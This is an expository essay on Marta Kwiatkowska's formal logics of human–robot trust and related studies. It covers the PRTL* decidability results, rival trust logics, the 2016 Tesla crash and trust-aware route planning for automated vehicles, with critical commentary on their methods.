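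The single-agent fragment brings back "eventually" and "always" but excludes rules like Bob's threshold of 0.7. A technical condition also requires that a trust formula stay true or stay false as long as Alice considers the same set of states possible, even if their probabilities change. This rules out trust that builds up slowly until it passes a threshold, which is how one might expect a person to come to rely on a robot.

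Huang and Kwiatkowska call the polynomial-time result very surprising, but it applies only to a fragment of the logic that cannot express degrees of trust, such as 70% trust. Every formula in this fragment has the form "whenever a task is complete, there is at least a given probability that Alice will eventually be certain of it." Such formulas could suit a robot that has to convince its supervisor that a parcel has arrived.

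One of the 2017 paper's examples falls outside all three fragments. It is the statement that, with probability 1, Alice will eventually trust Bob to at least degree q, where q is less than 1. The bounded fragment has no "eventually", the single-agent fragment doesn't allow trust inside a statement of probability, and the almost-sure fragment allows only complete trust. Replacing "with probability 1" with "in every possible future" makes the statement fit the single-agent fragment, provided the model meets the technical condition.

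Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest letting agents' memories fade, since people remember recent experiences better. They note that the problem becomes decidable if agents discard memories past a certain age.

### Rival logics and the missing evidence

Jamal Bentahar's group at Concordia University in Montreal has taken a different approach that leaves out most of the psychology. *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems* (Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, 2020) presents a logic that treats trust as a basic relation rather than deriving it from beliefs. Each agent keeps a record with a value for every other agent. Alice trusts Bob to do a task if the task is done in every other reachable state where her value for him is the same as now. Trust is all or nothing in this logic, which also covers groups and chains of trust, as when a patient trusts a specialist because she trusts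 her doctor.

Because their logic is simple, Drawel and colleagues can translate its formulas into an ordinary temporal logic and check them with NuSMV, an existing model checker. They verified a protocol for buyers and sellers in systems of up to 66 agents and about 2.4 quadrillion states. The largest system took roughly half an hour.

Two further logics from the group add degrees of trust. Drawel, Bentahar and Qu (2020), in *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time*, also built a model checker and tried it on a health-care scenario. Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022), in *Quantitative Group Trust*, define the degree of trust as the proportion of such states in which the task is done. They cite the 2017 trust logic as an example of the standard approach, which uses probabilities and beliefs. They avoid both because agents that meet only briefly may never collect enough data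 to judge each other.

However, counting states treats common and rare outcomes alike. Suppose a robot crosses the road safely 99 times in 100, and the model has one state for a safe crossing and one for a collision. Its degree of trust is then 1/2, and this changes if the modeller splits the collision into two states. Bentahar and colleagues also leave the trustee's ability for future work, so their logic has no counterpart to competence trust. A later paper, *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024), proposes basing trust on verifying an agent's actual ability in a given setting instead of on its reputation or past behaviour.

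None of these logics establishes whether the numbers in PRTL\* resemble the trust that people feel. Huang and Kwiatkowska's two papers contain definitions, proofs and the trust game, whose probabilities are illustrative, but no working tool or experiment with human subjects. In 2019, they named a model checker for the bounded fragment as the natural next step. They also pointed to sensors that estimate a person's trust in a machine from brain activity and skin response. Such readings could supply the priors and could be used to check whether the calculated trust values are right.

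## Her views on trust between people and machines

Mathematics alone cannot show how much people trust their machines, and since 2016 Kwiatkowska has argued that computer scientists can't settle the question by themselves. *Social Trust* calls for interdisciplinary work on how trust affects decisions to cooperate or compete with robots. In *Defining trust helps robots behave*, a magazine article from winter 2017, Lahijanian reports that Kwiatkowska's group had organised two workshops on the subject and planned a third at FLoC, a large logic conference in Oxford. The article lists open questions, including how to measure trust, how to model its changes, and how to design a robot that provably meets trust requirements when it works with a person.

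### Trust in both directions

In her 2017 Hay Festival talk, *When to Trust a Robot…*, Kwiatkowska discussed how people can know when to trust a robot and how much robots should trust people. She returned to both questions at a conference in Cambridge on 3–4 November 2017. Science in Poland covered the conference in an undated article, *Will we trust autonomous cars?*; the conference dates come from the Polish Academy of Sciences' *Science Polish Perspectives SPP conference series*.

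The article quotes her directly only three times, and the rest is the reporter's summary or background. It describes some drivers who nearly panic with an autopilot on and others who doze off in motorway traffic. The reporter does not attribute this observation to Kwiatkowska, though it fits her concern with both undertrust and overtrust.

"People can really be bold," Kwiatkowska said of drivers. According to the reporter, she explained that they sometimes test a car with foolish commands, so designers should consider when a car should not trust them. Her trust logic allows for this, since either agent in it can be a machine. But the simulated car in her study with Michelmore and colleagues hands over control without checking whether the person is fit to drive.

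She also asked the audience which car they would rather drive, "one that sacrifices the passenger or one that guarantees the passenger's safety". In the reporter's version of the dilemma, a car cannot brake in time for a group of pedestrians but could swerve into a tree. Kwiatkowska added that manufacturers also face a problem, because they are supposed to protect their passengers. Multi-objective synthesis could compute the trade-off between risk to passengers and risk to pedestrians, but a person would still have to choose. According to the reporter, she also said that engineers, social scientists and people who shape policy will need to work together on the next step.

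### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on autopilot struck a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Huang and Kwiatkowska blamed the driver's overtrust and suggested that his personal motivation and preferences had probably played a part. They published this before the US National Transportation Safety Board had finished its investigation. The board adopted its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, in September 2017.

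The NTSB agreed that the driver had relied too much on the automation, but it also found that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the autopilot's design had contributed to the crash. The design allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods and to use the system in ways that went against Tesla's own warnings. The board said Tesla could have done more to prevent such misuse (Fortune, 2017). After a later fatal crash at Delray Beach, also in Florida, the NTSB reached a similar finding and faulted Tesla for not limiting the system to the conditions it was designed for.

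Overtrust was part of the explanation for the crash, but Huang and Kwiatkowska's account leaves out the manufacturer's share, which affects the choice of remedy. If overtrust comes from a driver's personality, the remedy would be to correct his estimate of the car. But if the car makes it easy to look away, engineers can change the car, for example by making it slow down when the driver stops watching the road. Such a car would not trust its driver unconditionally, so Kwiatkowska's question about how much robots should trust people is closer to the NTSB's concerns than her paper's diagnosis of the crash is.

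### Proof before trust

Her third quotation from Cambridge was about cameras: "Sometimes one pixel can change the image classification." In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce an example in which a neural network classifies a red traffic light as green after a single pixel in the dashboard-camera image is turned green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial and that the danger depends on whether the car has a fallback. Still, it shows why experience is an uncertain basis for trust, since a driver who has watched her car stop at a hundred red lights could not foresee this error.

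Kwiatkowska's keynote on 17 October 2019, also called *When to trust AI*, was about such errors. Its abstract describes them as a reason for concern about whether the technology is ready for widespread use. By 2023, she held that provable guarantees are essential if people are to trust AI with decisions that could cause serious harm. She and Zhang also warned of a rushed roll-out, given people's "natural propensity" to overtrust automation.

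One such guarantee is a distance within which no change to an image alters the network's answer. For one image of a "keep right" sign, an algorithm proved that the answer was safe up to a distance of 1.463, and the smallest change it found that altered the answer was at a distance of about 3. Whether any change between those distances would alter the answer is unknown. Kwiatkowska and Zhang wrote that such methods remained limited to networks with few inputs and would need significant improvements to handle realistic tasks such as detecting objects. By their standard, then, the camera systems in cars did not yet warrant full trust.

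People are already riding in driverless cars without waiting for proofs of safety. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was providing 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in the United States by March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By 1 September it was carrying public riders in parts of 14 cities, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026). Kwiatkowska's remarks from 2017 mostly concern a driver who supervises the car. A robotaxi passenger who loses confidence can choose another taxi next time but can't take over the driving.

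### Planning around a driver's trust

A supervising driver's trust affects what the car can do, because a driver who distrusts the car is more likely to take over. A planner can therefore treat trust as a hidden quantity and infer it from the driver's behaviour, much as the robot on the grid inferred its position. In an example with invented numbers, the planner initially assigns equal probability to high and low trust. In its model, a high-trust driver takes over near a pedestrian with probability 0.2 and a low-trust driver with probability 0.8. If the driver takes over, the probability of high trust falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the planner might then choose a road with easier hazards.

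Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues built a route planner on this idea in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021). Kwiatkowska was not an author, but her FUN2MODEL project helped fund the work, and her long-standing collaborator David Parker took part.

The researchers began with an online study in which 100 people watched videos of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck in the next lane. Participants said whether they would take over, saw how the car or a human driver handled the hazard, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Each person did this nine times. Trust was more likely to rise when people left the car in charge, and it tended to stay level or fall when they took over.

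From these answers, the team estimated how trust changes and how it affects takeovers. The takeover formula uses b, the driver's belief that the car can handle the hazard, which depends on trust. It also uses a score for each outcome. With a pedestrian ahead, the car scores 3 if it copes and −9 if it fails:

Probability of leaving the car in charge = 1 / (1 + e^−(3b − 9(1 − b)))

For an obstacle the scores are 2 and −6, and for a truck 1 and 0. The formula then gives these probabilities of a takeover:

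| Driver's belief that the car will cope | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

This model fitted the online answers better than one in which belief stays constant. Sheng and colleagues then tested two routes in a driving simulator with 22 people, 11 on each route. The planner that accounted for trust had chosen a route with a truck, an empty road, an obstacle and then a pedestrian. The planner that ignored trust had chosen one with the pedestrian first and the truck last.

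Drivers on the trust-based route took over less often and scored higher, a difference statistically significant at the 1% level. They also gave more positive answers in a survey after the drive. But none of the 22 drivers took over for the truck. The formula gives even a driver with complete confidence in the car a 27% chance of doing so, which implies at least six or so takeovers. The formula correctly predicted that pedestrians would prompt the most takeovers and trucks the fewest, but not how often people would take over.

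The comparison between the routes is also less informative than it looks. Both had the same hazards in a different order, and the simulated car could handle all of them, though the drivers didn't know this. Manual driving scored zero, so the score measured only how often people let the car drive, with more weight on the harder hazards. A planner that ignores trust would rate the two routes equally, since they differ only in the order of the hazards, and could just as well have picked the one that did better.

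The experiment suggests that people who meet easy hazards first interfere less with a car that doesn't need their help. If the car were unreliable, the same route could be dangerous, because drivers would be more inclined to rely on it by the time they reached the pedestrian. The scoring would not necessarily prevent this, since a car that failed with one pedestrian in five would average 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6, still more than the zero for manual driving. For ethical reasons, the online videos included no crashes or near-crashes, so the trust model was built without data on how people respond when a car fails.

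Sheng and colleagues also used PRISM to compute trade-offs between trust and other aims. The shortest route differed from the one that gave the highest trust on arrival, and a third route offered a compromise.

### Trust as a requirement

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up study, which Kwiatkowska co-authored, reused the trust model from the online study but made trust part of the task itself. In one task, the car had to visit three junctions in order without the driver's trust ever falling to the lowest level. On arrival, the probability that the driver's trust was 6 or 7 had to be at least 0.5. This last condition concerns the car's belief about the driver, so the researchers used a temporal logic that can describe beliefs as well as physical states.

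However, their formula for the task has a flaw. It requires that trust not be low *until* the car *eventually* visits the junctions and arrives with high trust. On any drive that will succeed, the "eventually" part is already true at the start, so the "until" is satisfied at once and the lower limit on trust never applies. The formula should require trust to stay above the limit until the car has actually arrived.

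The team tested the method in a simulator with 21 drivers. Each driver took a trust-aware route and the shortest route for each of two tasks. The algorithm had computed that the best achievable probabilities of success were 0.836 for the first task and 0.729 for the second. On the trust-aware routes, 18 of the 21 drivers succeeded at the first task and 17 at the second. Yu and colleagues take this as validation, but with such a small sample, 18 successes out of 21 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.97.

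The advantage over the shortest routes was also small. Across both tasks, 85% of the trust-aware drives met the requirements, compared with 77.5% of those on the shortest routes, a difference of about three drives in 40. Trust averaged 4.60 on the seven-point scale for the trust-aware drives and 4.39 for the others. The researchers report no significance test for either difference, so chance could explain both.

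Drivers who saw the car handle the same kind of hazard repeatedly did not always trust it more, and trust that had stayed low for a long time was hard to rebuild. Unlike some of these drivers, Alice in Huang and Kwiatkowska's trust game updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, so she would grow more confident after each good outcome unless she was already certain. Participants also said they might have trusted the car more if they had noticed it braking earlier for pedestrians. A change in driving style could provide this, but a route planner can't.

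### Calibration, explanation and recourse

People need to match their trust to a system's real ability, so more trust is not always better. Huang and Kwiatkowska credit John Lee and Katrina See, who reviewed research on trust in automation in 2004, with recognising this. The trust logic can express the idea, as in the test for whether Alice overtrusts Bob.

The planning studies address only undertrust. Sheng and colleagues' scoring rewards drivers for leaving the car in charge, and Yu and colleagues' requirements set a minimum for trust but no maximum, although their logic could express one. For example, an engineer could require that when the car approaches a road it handles badly, the probability that the driver's trust is 6 or 7 must be below 0.1. The planner would then have to avoid such roads when the driver was overconfident. To write this requirement, the engineer would need to know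 which roads the car handles badly, which verification could help establish.

The computer scientist Michael Winikoff argues that trust also depends on explanations and on what happens after a failure. In *How to make robots that we can trust* (Route Fifty, 2017), he says that a prerequisite for trust is recourse, a way for people to get compensation if an autonomous system harms them. Recourse lets people trust an imperfect system. It could come through the courts or through insurance, perhaps like New Zealand's accident compensation scheme. Winikoff warns that lawsuits could pit individuals against large multinational companies.

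Kwiatkowska has said much more about explanation than about recourse. Huang and Kwiatkowska present their logic as a way to explain decisions that depend on trust. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that find a small set of features, such as a few words in a film review, that guarantee a network's answer even if the other features change within set limits. Such an explanation could help an investigator establish why a network made a mistake. On recourse, she and Zhang assume that AI safety needs regulation and clear accountability, but they leave the details to others.

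Recourse is also hard to fit into her definition of trust. If a hospital's insurer promises to pay for any accident, the robot is no more likely to cross the road safely. Cognitive trust is an estimate of what the robot will do, so the manager's should stay the same, yet the manager may now be willing to send the robot out.
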